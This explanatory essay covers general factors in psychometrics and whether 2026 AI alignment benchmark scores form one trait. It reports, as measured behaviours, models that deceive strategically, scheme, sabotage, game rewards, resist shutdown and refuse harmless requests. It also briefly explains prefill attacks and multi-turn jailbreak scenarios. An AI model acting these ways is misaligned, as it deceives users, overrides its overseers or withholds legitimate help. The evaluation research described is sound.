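# General Factors in Psychometrics and the Reading of AI Safety Scores as One Trait

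## What are a positive manifold and a general factor?

In psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental traits, a *general factor* is a single statistical dimension on which all the scores in a set load in the same direction. One appears whenever people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The best-known example is *g*, the general factor in human cognitive test scores. Psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether *g* is a real property of the people who take the tests or only a convenient summary of their results. They have since had the same argument about personality questionnaires, and in 2026 it extended to the safety scores of language models, the AI systems that produce text. All three disputes rely on a few statistical ideas, most of which go back to a study of schoolchildren.

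### Spearman's schoolboys

Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, wanted to know whether the simple sensory tests then popular in laboratories were related to intelligence outside the laboratory. For *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he tested, among others, the boys of a preparatory school. He had their age-adjusted ranks in four school subjects, a ranking of their musical ability, and a measure of their pitch discrimination, which was the smallest difference between two tones that each boy could hear. Because musical practice improves pitch discrimination, he kept only the 22 boys who took music lessons.

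He then worked out the correlation for each pair of measures. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise in perfect step, 0 when there is no linear relation between them, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other. These were his results:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
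| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Psychologists call this a *positive manifold*, meaning a set of scores in which all, or nearly all, pairwise correlations are positive. The correlation between classics and French is unsurprising, but the boys' ability to tell tones apart correlated more strongly with classics (0.66) than with music (0.40), which is much odder.

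Spearman found a similar but weaker pattern at a village school, where he compared three kinds of sensory discrimination with ratings of the children's intelligence by three people. All nine correlations were positive, with a minimum of 0.25 and an average of 0.38. In a younger group from the same school, pitch discrimination and rated intelligence had a correlation of −0.25. But the older children in that group had finer hearing and lower ratings, and when Spearman corrected for measurement error and removed the effect of age, the correlation became +0.41. The group was small and he put little weight on the result, but it illustrates how a third variable can hide a correlation or reverse its sign. A third variable can also create a correlation in the same way.

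Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that each also involves something specific to itself. He declined to say what the function was.

### From a table of correlations to one number

A *factor* is a dimension that a researcher derives from the correlations among several scores, and a *loading* is how strongly one score is related to that dimension. With a single factor and scores on a common scale, the loading is the correlation between the two. Spearman called this "saturation". After correcting for measurement error, he put the correlation with general intelligence at 0.99 for classics, 0.86 for mathematics and 0.70 for music. Squaring a loading gives the share of a score's variance (its spread across people) that is associated with the factor, so by his figures about half of the variance in musical ability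 was associated with general intelligence.

The easiest way to get such a dimension today is *principal component analysis*. We first rescale each test to have a variance of 1, then give each test a weight and add up each person's weighted scores. The *first principal component* is the weighted total with the largest variance when the squared weights add up to 1. Without that limit, bigger weights could increase the variance indefinitely. Each later component is the total with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier components. A component's variance is its *eigenvalue*. With k tests, the eigenvalues add up to k, so an eigenvalue divided by k is the *share of variance explained* by that component.

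The first component can be worked out by hand for four tests that all correlate 0.5 with one another. The tests are interchangeable, so their weights must be equal, at ½ each. The variance of the weighted total is the sum, over all sixteen cells of the 4 × 4 correlation table, of weight times weight times correlation. The four diagonal cells, which hold each test's correlation with itself, contribute 4 × ¼ × 1 = 1. The other twelve contribute 12 × ¼ × 0.5 = 1.5. The first eigenvalue is therefore 2.5, or 62.5% of the total variance of 4. The other three components split the remaining 1.5 evenly, at 0.5 each. A test's loading on a component is its weight times the square root of the eigenvalue, so every test's loading on the first component is ½ × 1.58, or 0.79.

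So four tests with ordinary correlations yield one component that accounts for most of the variance, five times as much as the next. For k tests that all share the same correlation r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)r. When the correlations differ, the first eigenvalue is at least as large as this formula gives with r as their mean. The size of a large first component is therefore mostly a restatement of the average correlation.

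The signs of the loadings are even less informative, because a table of positive correlations always has a first component on which every test loads positively. Suppose that all the correlations are positive, but the total with the largest variance has some positive weights and some negative ones. Each cell that pairs a positive weight with a negative one then subtracts from the variance. Making the negative weights positive, without changing their sizes, would make those cells add to the variance and leave every other cell unchanged. The variance would rise, so the original total could not have had the largest variance. A similar step rules out weights of zero.

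The general result is called the Perron–Frobenius theorem. Shalizi (2015) writes in *Factor Models in Statistics* that people may call this dimension a general factor, but it has to appear when someone fits a factor model to correlations that are all positive. Krijnen (2004) showed that the loadings in a one-factor model must also be positive. Finding a general factor in a positive manifold is therefore not a separate discovery from finding the manifold.

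The guarantee lapses when a few of the correlations are negative. *Long only portfolios and the Perron Frobenius theorem*, the abstract of a talk on stock returns, notes that the first component, which analysts often read as "the market", may then be all positive or include negative values. When nearly all the correlations among a set of scores are positive, loadings that all have the same sign are therefore only slightly more informative than when the arithmetic guarantees them.

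### Components, factors and the tetrad condition

Principal component analysis only summarises the data and makes no claim about where the correlations came from. *Factor analysis* produces similar-looking output, but it assumes an unobserved variable and treats each score as the sum of a loading times that variable and a remainder specific to the test. Revelle's textbook chapter, *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, describes the difference using arrows, which run from the tests to the component in a component model, because the component is a sum of the tests, and from the factor to the tests in a factor model.

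Factors and components also account for different shares of the variance. In the example of the four tests, a single factor reproduces the correlations of 0.5 if each test loads √0.5, or about 0.71, because the correlation between two tests that share only a factor is the product of their loadings. The factor then accounts for 50% of the variance, compared with 62.5% for the component, which also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Revelle shows the same gap in a correlation table built from six known loadings between 0.9 and 0.4. Factor analysis recovered all six exactly and gave the factor 45% of the variance, while the first component took 52% and overstated the lowest loadings.

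That product rule makes the one-factor idea testable. Let four tests have loadings a, b, c and d. If the tests share only one factor, the first two correlate at ab and the last two at cd, and the product of these correlations is abcd. The other two ways of pairing the tests also give abcd, so the three products must be equal. This requirement is called the *tetrad condition*. In 1904 Spearman had only an early form of it, which he called a hierarchy. The correlations in his table fall along the rows and down the columns, except for a few ties and one reversal, where mathematics correlates 0.45 with pitch and 0.51 with music. His four school subjects come fairly close to meeting the full condition, with products of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47 in a sample of 22 boys.

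A positive manifold can also fail the condition badly. For example, two verbal tests might correlate 0.7 with each other, two spatial tests might do the same, and each verbal test might correlate 0.3 with each spatial test. The three products are then 0.49, 0.09 and 0.09, so no single factor could have produced this table. Yet the correlations are all positive, and the first component has an eigenvalue of 2.3, loadings of 0.76 on all four tests, and accounts for 57.5% of the variance. Someone who saw only the first component would find it very hard to tell this case from one in which all the correlations were 0.5.

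Passing the tetrad test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a gap too large for chance rules out a single factor as the full explanation. A single common cause could have produced a table that passes, but other mechanisms may produce one too.

### The same arithmetic with models in place of pupils

The same calculations can be applied to AI systems' test scores. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many AI systems to compare them. A program can mark tasks that have right answers, but alignment benchmarks mostly lack them because they test conduct, such as whether a model stays honest under pressure or accepts being shut down. Researchers therefore often use a *judge model*, a language model that scores other models' responses against written criteria. An *alignment score* is a model's average mark for one kind of behaviour over many tasks.

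*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) presents a benchmark of 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. In one scenario, a user presents a business plan with bad economics and then claims experience at a startup accelerator. The model passes if it stands by its criticism, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, gives a mark from 1 to 5. The results form a table with a row for each of the 24 models tested and a column for each behaviour, like Spearman's table of boys and school subjects. Petrova and Burden call the first component of this table a general alignment factor.

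Two of the statistics Petrova and Burden report are common in this literature and easy to over-read. One is *parallel analysis*, a check on how many components to keep. Even unrelated scores will correlate somewhat in a small sample, and principal component analysis will produce a first component from those chance correlations. So the researcher generates many tables of random numbers with the same rows and columns as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps only the real components whose eigenvalues exceed, usually, 95% of the random ones. With only 24 models for 37 scores, chance alone can produce large eigenvalues. Petrova and Burden found a random threshold of 5.34, whereas unrelated scores in an unlimited sample would give eigenvalues of 1. Only their first component, with an eigenvalue of 22.28, passed the threshold.

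That rules out noise as the explanation for the correlations. But the random tables contain no structure at all, so exceeding their eigenvalues shows that something links the scores without identifying what it is. The method can also miss a real second dimension. Eigenvalues have a fixed sum, so a very large first one leaves little for the rest, and the second can fall below a threshold that comes from data without any first dimension.

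The other statistic is *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of how dependable a total score is. Roughly, it estimates how well the total from this set of tests would correlate with the total from another set of the same size and kind. Its standardised form needs only the number of scores, k, and their mean correlation, r:

alpha = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Four tests with a mean correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 2 / 2.5, or 0.80. Petrova and Burden's 37 scores had a mean correlation of 0.540, for which the formula gives 0.978, the figure they report. They take this as a sign that the behaviours measure a common construct, but alpha alone can't support that conclusion. Alpha rises with the number of scores, so 37 scores with a mean correlation of only 0.2 would reach 0.90. It can also be high when the scores measure two separate things. Forty scores in two blocks of twenty, with correlations of 0.6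 within each block and zero between the blocks, have a mean correlation of 0.29 and an alpha of 0.94.

The mean correlation, alpha and the size of the first component provide largely the same evidence, so high values on all three amount to a single finding.

### Cause or index

The correlation table alone cannot show what the general factor represents. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, describe two readings. On the *common-cause model*, also called reflective, the factor stands for one real property that produces all the scores. On the *index model*, also called formative, the general score is only a summary computed from the separate scores. Their example of an index is the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which rises when the shares in it rise but does not cause economic growth.

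The readings differ on what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose a tutor drills a boy in French until his marks go up. On the common-cause model, his other marks should stay where they were, because the causal arrows run from the general ability to French and the drilling did not change that ability. His French mark has just become a worse guide to it. If some treatment raised the general ability itself, every mark should rise in proportion to its loading. On the index model, the drilling raises the index according to the weight French has in it, but the model gives no reason to expect the other marks to change. This model has no general ability for a treatment to raise, so anyone who wants to raise all the marks has to find what affects each of them.

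Changing one score and watching the rest therefore may not distinguish the two models, since both allow the other scores to stay the same. The common-cause model differs in predicting that changing a single underlying cause would move all the scores in fixed proportions. If drilling in French did raise the mathematics marks, neither model in its plain form would explain it. Either the two subjects would have to be directly linked, or the drilling would have to have affected more than French.

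The choice also matters for building tests. If there is a common cause, replacing one good indicator with another may change the precision of the measurement but not what is measured. An index, however, is defined by the tests it includes. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom conclude that the reasons for preferring one index to another are therefore practical, mainly how well it predicts whatever people care about. They add that the choice of software does not determine whether a score reflects a common cause or is an index. Without a common cause, the scores from a factor analysis are weighted sums like any others, and they describe using factor analysis to compute them as "cutting butter with a razor".

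Critics of g have long accused its defenders of *reification*, the mistake of treating a statistical summary as a thing. The charge partly fits Spearman. He was cautious in 1904 about the nature of his function, but he came to regard g as tapping a "mental energy", as Science News' *Essence of g* recounts. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two senses of g. Psychometric g, the dimension that factor analysis yields, is well established, but psychological g, a property of people that would explain that dimension, is controversial. Reification means inferring psychological g from psychometric g without further evidence.

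Defenders of g can reply that scientists routinely infer unobserved causes from correlations, and are often right to. Physicians considered measles a single disease long before anyone isolated the virus, because fever, cough and rash kept appearing together. The statistician David Bartholomew, whom van der Maas and colleagues quote, argued that positive correlations among test scores make a "prima facie case" for a common underlying variable. That seems right, and it is enough to show that positing g is not in itself a mistake.

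But researchers did eventually find the measles virus, and they did so without relying on the correlation between coughs and rashes. Candidates for g have included processing speed, working memory and brain size, but as of 2006, van der Maas and colleagues wrote that none had been generally accepted as the single cause. Bartholomew himself granted that "some other mechanism could have produced the correlation". Psychologists have worked out at least two such mechanisms in detail. In one, tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small elements, and in the other, they correlate because growth in one ability promotes growth in others.

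## Do the safety scores of language models share a general factor?

Petrova and Burden found a strong general factor across their 37 alignment scores. Other teams ran comparable analyses in 2026 and got different results: a single factor within a test of refusals, two or three factors across eight safety benchmarks, and only weak correlations among the models of one developer. Much of the disagreement seems to come from which behaviours each team scored.

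### Thirty-seven behaviours and 24 models

Petrova and Burden sorted their behaviours into six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, corrigibility (accepting human correction and control) and scheming (pursuing hidden goals). Of the 904 scenarios, 239 test non-manipulation and only 75 test robustness. Two automated tools generated some scenarios, the researchers wrote others by hand, and people reviewed all the machine-made ones. Many scenarios run over several turns. One begins with harmless questions about passwords and ends with a request for ways to talk Google into opening someone else's account.

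The 24 models came from nine developers: four each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, three each from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, and one each from xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Their average scores on the five-point scale varied widely, from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The closed models averaged 4.05, compared with 3.41 for models whose weights anyone can download.

The study dropped 27 scenarios on which every model got the same score, then correlated the 37 behaviours with one another. Of the 666 pairs, 95.3% were positively correlated. The median correlation was 0.598 and the mean was 0.540. The first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for 7.8%, and 36 of the 37 behaviours loaded positively on the first.

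### What the loadings measure

Behaviours that involve deceiving or manipulating users load most heavily on the component. Strategic deception and preference falsification (misrepresenting one's own abilities and limits) both load at 0.963, and the eight behaviours in the non-manipulation category average 0.91. Corrigibility has the lowest category average, at 0.55, followed by robustness at 0.57.

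It would be easy to conclude that accepting correction is only loosely related to the rest of alignment, but a low loading can also mean that the models barely differed. Some of the behaviours for which Petrova and Burden report both figures are set out here:

| Behaviour | Gap between best and worst model (points) | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 3.68 | 0.963 |
| Long-horizon sabotage | 3.68 | 0.928 |
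| Privacy protection | 3.78 | 0.809 |
| Harmful content | 1.00 | 0.663 |
| Self-preferential bias | 0.74 | 0.496 |
| Prefill attacks | 2.96 | 0.493 |
| Corrigibility | 0.72 | 0.468 |
| Evaluation awareness | 0.60 | 0.365 |

Every model scored between 4.22 and 4.94 on corrigibility. With all the scores so close to the ceiling, much of the difference between models may be noise, which does not correlate with scores on other behaviours. Harder scenarios might well raise corrigibility's loading on the general factor.

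Prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply so that it continues from a compliant start, are a more interesting exception. The models' scores differed by almost three points, yet the general component accounts for only about a quarter of the variance (0.493 squared). Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, scored only 3.36. Robustness was also the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. If these data contain a second trait, resistance to attack is a better candidate than corrigibility.

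Only self-preservation has a negative loading, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that models with high general scores show less self-preserving behaviour, and they suggest a tension between pursuing goals persistently and accepting shutdown. But their published marking criteria seem to imply the opposite. In the example scenario, a user asks whether the model would like its kill switch removed, and a model that supports keeping the switch gets a 5. If the other self-preservation scenarios are marked the same way, the negative loading means that models with higher general scores did slightly worse on them.

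I would not rely on either reading, though. With 24 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The strongest negative correlation in the table, between self-preservation and resisting harmful system prompts, is −0.260. The data therefore show no clear relation between self-preservation and the other scores.

### One number reported several ways

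Petrova and Burden conclude from the factor that evaluators might need fewer tests, because a few well-chosen behaviours could stand in for the rest. They also suggest that training on one behaviour might improve others, and that a model's general score might predict how it will do on behaviours nobody has tested yet.

They had fewer models than behaviours, which ruled out the standard checks of sampling adequacy, and they say the structure may not be stable. They also acknowledge that the scenarios are in English and reflect mostly Western norms, and that the correlations could be an artifact of developers training for many objectives in similar ways. In that case, the scores would rise together without a unified construct behind them.

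Against the worry about sample size they offer one main defence, which is that several indicators converge: the positive manifold, the share of variance, alpha and parallel analysis. This defence is weak, because alpha and the first eigenvalue largely restate the mean correlation. If all 37 scores had correlated at exactly 0.540, the first eigenvalue would have been

1 + 36 × 0.540 = 20.4

which is 55% of the total variance. The reported figures are 22.28 and 60.2%. The extra five percentage points come from unevenness in the correlations, since some behaviours hang together more closely than others.

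Parallel analysis also adds little, because a mean correlation of about 0.12 would have been enough to bring the first eigenvalue to the test's threshold of 5.34. At that correlation, alpha would have been 0.84, which many researchers would call good. So the two indicators that seem to most strongly confirm a general factor would have been favourable even if the behaviours had been only weakly related.

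The defence also leaves the number of dimensions fairly open. The data rule out two large, unrelated groups of behaviours, which would have produced two components of similar size. But parallel analysis could not have found a separate robustness trait in this table, because only three of the 37 scores belong to the robustness category. Even if those three had correlated perfectly with one another and not at all with the rest, their component would have had an eigenvalue of 3, which is below the threshold. Petrova and Burden also report no test of fit, such as the tetrad condition, that would show whether a single factor reproduces the correlations.

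The suggestion to use shorter tests is better supported, at least for ranking similar models on similar scenarios. With a mean correlation of 0.540 between behaviours, eight behaviours are enough for an alpha of 0.90. But a short test made of high-loading behaviours would miss most of what the prefill attacks revealed.

### Eight benchmarks without a positive manifold

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, took eight existing safety benchmarks and ran them on up to 192 models. They used *item response theory*, a method of scoring in which every test question has properties of its own. In their version, a question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and a model has an ability θ. The probability that the model gives the answer that earns the point is

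P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time when the question's discrimination, a, is 1 and 95% of the time when a is 3. Discrimination therefore measures how sharply a question separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. Unlike plain pass rates, abilities stay comparable when models have answered different questions.

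"Ability" here means only a tendency to give the response the benchmark's designers wanted. On most of the benchmarks, that means refusing a harmful request, but on OR-Bench-Hard it means answering a harmless prompt that looks harmful.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated one ability per benchmark for each language model, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score for every question. A single factor explained 47% of the variance but fit poorly. Its RMSEA, which measures how far the correlations implied by the factor model are from the observed ones, was 0.32, and a close fit requires less than about 0.06. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. No solution met the RMSEA standard, but the team adopted the three-factor solution, which was the first to pass a different fit criterion.

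They treat "at least two" as the safe conclusion. An analysis of the individual questions supported this because it clearly rejected one dimension and showed only modest gains after the second. The number of factors also depended on the method. Parallel analysis based on principal components kept two, and the version matched to their factor analysis kept three. They note that the principal-component version, which Petrova and Burden appear to have used, tends to keep too few.

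| Benchmark | What it tests | Scorer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | fine-tuned language model | refusal strictness |
| AHB | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests | language model | refusal strictness (reversed) |
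| TruthfulQA | truthful answers | text-similarity measure | truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier | truthfulness |
| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | string matching | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | harm that depends on context | string matching | contextual harm |

The factor names may not describe what the factors measure. Do-Not-Answer is a refusal benchmark but was grouped with TruthfulQA, and AdvBench consists of plainly harmful requests but was grouped under contextual harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the loadings, not as validated constructs. The factors also match the scoring methods. Every benchmark in the refusal factor uses a language model as judge, both in the contextual-harm factor use string matching (a search for set phrases), and the remaining two use neither. Some of the three-factor structure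 could therefore be *method variance*, meaning differences between scores caused by how they were measured.

The scorers don't explain the negative correlations as easily, though. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate 0.89 with each other, and both correlate about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, even though a language model judges all three. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. AHB, which disguises harmful requests in unusual literary styles, correlates −0.56 with TruthfulQA. The mean correlation across all eight benchmarks is 0.10, so there is no positive manifold.

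A single factor nevertheless explained 47% of the variance, because strong negative correlations contribute to a factor as much as strong positive ones do. In the analysis of individual questions, HarmBench loaded on the single dimension at 0.92 and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64. A factor can therefore explain a sizable share of the variance even when tests load on it in opposite directions, so we also have to look at the signs of the loadings.

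Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that a high score means refusing, raises the mean correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from −0.18 to 0.78. This is statistically legitimate, but the resulting factor measures how readily a model refuses, and models at the high end refuse harmless questions about dangerous-sounding subjects. The choice of which end of a safety score counts as "good" can therefore decide whether a general factor of goodness appears. Intelligence tests rarely have this problem, because everyone agrees that solving more problems is better.

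### One factor inside a refusal test

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to support a single factor. The researchers used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages, written to get a model to help with 18 kinds of harm, from theft to self-harm. They sampled ten responses to each prompt in each language from 61 model configurations and had GPT-5.2 judge the roughly 1.9 million responses. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, close to the ratio in Petrova and Burden's data, and the researchers concluded that safety is "primarily unidimensional".

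Their best evidence is how little correlation remains after accounting for the single factor. If theft, weapons and fraud each involved a separate tendency, responses to prompts of the same kind should still correlate after the researchers subtract what a model's general tendency to refuse and each prompt's difficulty predict. The leftover correlations averaged 0.027 within a category and 0.004 between categories. So once a model's general tendency to refuse is known, knowing how it handles one theft prompt barely helps predict how it will handle another.

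One weakness is that the 61 configurations come from only 16 models, run at up to four settings that control how random the output is, and each model behaved almost identically across its settings. The researchers repeated their main analysis on the 16 models alone and got nearly the same ranking, but they report no check of the number of factors in that analysis. Another weakness is that on XSafety, a second multilingual test, the ratio of eigenvalues fell to 3.31, barely above their cut-off of 3, a result they call borderline.

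More importantly, a model passes all 18 categories in the same way, by declining, whether the subject is anthrax or car theft. If Spearman had given his schoolboys 18 French vocabulary tests on different topics and found one factor, he would have learned that French vocabulary is a single skill, which is worth knowing, but not whether it correlates with ability in mathematics. A factor deserves the name "alignment" only if it is shared by behaviours that call for different acts, such as admitting a mistake, accepting shutdown and declining to help with a crime.

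So Zhang and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mostly agree. Models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse others, which also fits the correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The two groups could conflict on whether this tendency extends beyond refusals, but MultiJail doesn't test that. In the eight-benchmark study, refusal strictness correlated at 0.01 with the truthfulness factor. This is some evidence against a broad factor, but it isn't decisive. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, which may be different from staying honest when a user pushes, as Petrova and Burden tested.

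MultiJail also counts some needless refusals as safe. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful its 315 prompts look, and it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details.

### Weak correlations among one developer's models

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for the same pattern across a much wider range of tests in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They collected the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on public and internal alignment evaluations, including tests of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), scheming, factuality and sycophancy. Like Petrova and Burden, they reversed scores where needed so that higher was always better, but the mean correlation between evaluations was only 0.107.

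That was still above chance, since randomly shuffled data gave values between −0.019 and 0.029. The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. The team reads this as a sign that alignment evaluations share some structure, which is fair, but it is far from evidence of a dominant general factor. They also found correlations within particular subsets of evaluations. A few such clusters can enlarge the first component even if no trait is common to the whole set.

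Part of the gap between 0.107 and 0.540 may come from the choice of models. OpenAI's models share much of their training, so they probably differ less from one another than models in a group that includes both Claude and Mistral. Correlations tend to shrink when the people or models tested are alike. If Spearman had tested only the best pupils in classics, his correlations would have been smaller too. The format of the tests may also contribute to the gap, because the evaluations in the OpenAI study varied more in format than scenarios written for one benchmark and marked by one judge.

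Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether training transfers. They replaced 5% of one model's reinforcement-learning data with health conversations in which the model earned reward for beneficial behaviour, then compared it with a model trained on standard data with the same amount of computing power. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. This supports Petrova and Burden's hope that training on one behaviour can help others. But the company's existing models show only weak correlations between evaluations. Transfer within a model therefore does not require a strong general factor across models, and correlations across finished models are a poor guide to the effects of further training.

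### Why the answers differ

| Study | Scores | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 37 behaviours in one benchmark, one judge | 24, from nine developers | mean correlation 0.54, one component kept |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | eight benchmarks, several kinds of scorer | 134, from many developers | mean correlation 0.10, at least two factors |
| Zhang and colleagues | refusals of 18 kinds of harm, one judge | 61 configurations of 16 models | one factor, borderline on a second test |
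| Jagadeesh and colleagues | many public and internal evaluations | OpenAI models only | mean correlation 0.107, first component 28.2% |

A narrow range of models might explain the low figure at OpenAI, but it can't explain the one in the eight-benchmark study. That study had the most varied models of the four studies, from one billion parameters to some of the largest available, and it still found strong negative correlations.

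The choice of tests explains more. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also report a mean correlation of 0.57 for a cluster of five harm benchmarks among their eight, slightly above Petrova and Burden's 0.540. Anyone who had run only those five would have found a first component with at least 66% of the variance (having few tests raises the share somewhat) and could have reported a general safety factor. Adding the other three benchmarks, with the same models, lowers the mean to 0.10.

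Petrova and Burden's selection is broader than those five benchmarks, as it includes honesty under pressure, respect for oversight and sabotage. This breadth supports their factor, but several of the behaviours are closely related. The list contains deception, deception resistance, strategic deception and lying by omission, as well as both privacy and privacy protection. Near-duplicates raise the mean correlation, as a second French test would have raised Spearman's. A list with one deception score and ten robustness scores would probably have given a weaker first component, even with the same models and judge.

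It is less clear whether they penalise over-caution. The top mark is for responses that remain helpful, so a curt refusal may lose a point. But none of the 37 behaviours is a tendency to refuse harmless requests. They print the marking criteria for four scenarios, and none of the fail criteria there covers being too careful. Their table also has no equivalent of OR-Bench-Hard, the benchmark with the strongest negative correlations in the larger study.

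Other researchers could check this without running new tests, since most of the 24 models also appear among the 192 and both teams have released their scores. If the general alignment factor is as broad as its name suggests, models that score high on it should do at least as well as the others on OR-Bench-Hard. If they do worse, much of the factor is probably strictness.

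## Can tests correlate because they draw on overlapping parts?

Two test scores will correlate if some of what produces one also produces the other. The shared part can differ from pair to pair, so a whole set of tests can correlate positively even if no single part contributes to all of them. The British educational researcher Godfrey Thomson developed this explanation of the positive manifold, called the *sampling account*, in opposition to Spearman. If it holds for language models, even a mean correlation of 0.54 between safety behaviours could arise without a general alignment trait.

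### Thomson's dice

Spearman had argued that only a general factor could produce his hierarchy of correlations. If tests correlated only because of *group factors*, which run through some tests but not all, he expected strong correlations within groups and weak ones between them. The result would be blocks of high correlations instead of a smooth decline. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, pointed out that this reasoning assumes the groups never overlap. He made his case with dice to avoid any argument about psychology.

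Throw some dice and add up the total. Then leave a few of them lying, throw some others, and add up a second total that includes the ones left lying. Because those dice count both times, the two totals correlate:

r = shared dice / √(dice in the first total × dice in the second total)

For example, totals of 20 and 21 dice with five in common correlate at 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.244.

Thomson designed ten "tests" from 145 dice. 109 of the dice counted in only one test each, and the other 36 counted in several tests but never more than five. The expected correlations between the tests still decreased along the rows and columns of their table, as Spearman required. They differed by an average of only 0.016 from those in a second table, in which 19 dice counted in every test. Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand test-takers to tell the two tables apart.

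He and his students then threw all 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's criterion, which should give a value of 1 if there is a general factor. The four pairs of columns that were strong enough to qualify gave an average of 1.04.

Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the result in advance. Thomson agreed that the overlaps weren't random, but replied that they would still have met Spearman's criterion, so meeting it could not prove a general factor existed. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, because the mathematics did not settle that question.

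### Why random overlap looks like one factor

Thomson later argued that chance alone can produce the overlaps. Suppose the mind has a large number N of small elements, or "bonds". People vary equally on every element, and strength on one doesn't predict strength on another. Test i uses each element with probability p_i, regardless of which elements the other tests use, and a person's score on the test is the sum of their strengths on the elements it uses.

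Test i then uses about p_i N elements, test j uses about p_j N, and the two share about p_i p_j N. Thomson's dice formula gives

r_ij = p_i p_j N / √(p_i N × p_j N) = √(p_i p_j)

The number of elements cancels out, so a test that uses 64% of them and one that uses 36% should correlate at √(0.64 × 0.36), or 0.48.

These correlations meet the tetrad condition. For four tests, the correlation of the first two times the correlation of the last two is √(p₁p₂p₃p₄), and the other two ways of pairing the tests give the same product. Real overlaps will differ from their expected sizes, but only slightly when there are many elements. A single factor therefore fits, and test i has a loading of √p_i.

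The factor behaves like the total of all N of a person's elements. That total shares p_i N elements with test i, so the two correlate at p_i N / √(p_i N × N), which is again √p_i. But the total is just a sum, and nothing makes the elements in it rise and fall together.

If each of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours used a random 54% of a large pool of elements, the behaviours would correlate at 0.54 on average. The first component and Cronbach's alpha would be about as large as those Petrova and Burden reported. But the chance that all 37 behaviours use a given element is 0.54 to the 37th power, or about one in eight billion, so a pool of a million elements would almost certainly contain none used by every behaviour.

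The squared loadings imply that strategic deception uses about 93% of the pool and corrigibility about 22%. These figures are rough, because component loadings tend to be too high and noise in the scores lowers them. Still, the 93% figure is awkward for the sampling account, because a behaviour that uses nearly every element of the pool is close to being a direct measure of it.

### Simulations without a general ability

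In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi simulated the random version with 11 tests, as many as in a widely used version of the Wechsler adult intelligence scale. Each test used a random selection from a pool of 500 shared abilities, plus up to 500 abilities of its own. There were 2,766 abilities in total, all independent, and only three were used in all 11 tests.

Shalizi then gave the tests to 1,000 simulated people. One factor accounted for 47.8% of the variance, and a standard test of fit did not reject a one-factor model (p = 0.709). That share was high by chance, as the average over 1,000 new versions of the simulation was 29.0%. But even the average is close to the figure for real intelligence tests, which he notes is often around a third.

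Thomson's formula predicts Shalizi's loadings quite well. The first test used 478 of the 500 shared abilities and 28 of its own, so it should correlate with the total of the shared abilities at 478 / √(506 × 500), or 0.95. Factor analysis gave it a loading of 0.955. The fifth test used 229 shared abilities and 473 of its own, so the formula predicts a loading of 0.39, and the actual loading was 0.416.

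Some defenders of g point out that it is heritable. Shalizi replies that this doesn't help us choose between the models, because if the small abilities are partly heritable, any weighted sum of them will be too.

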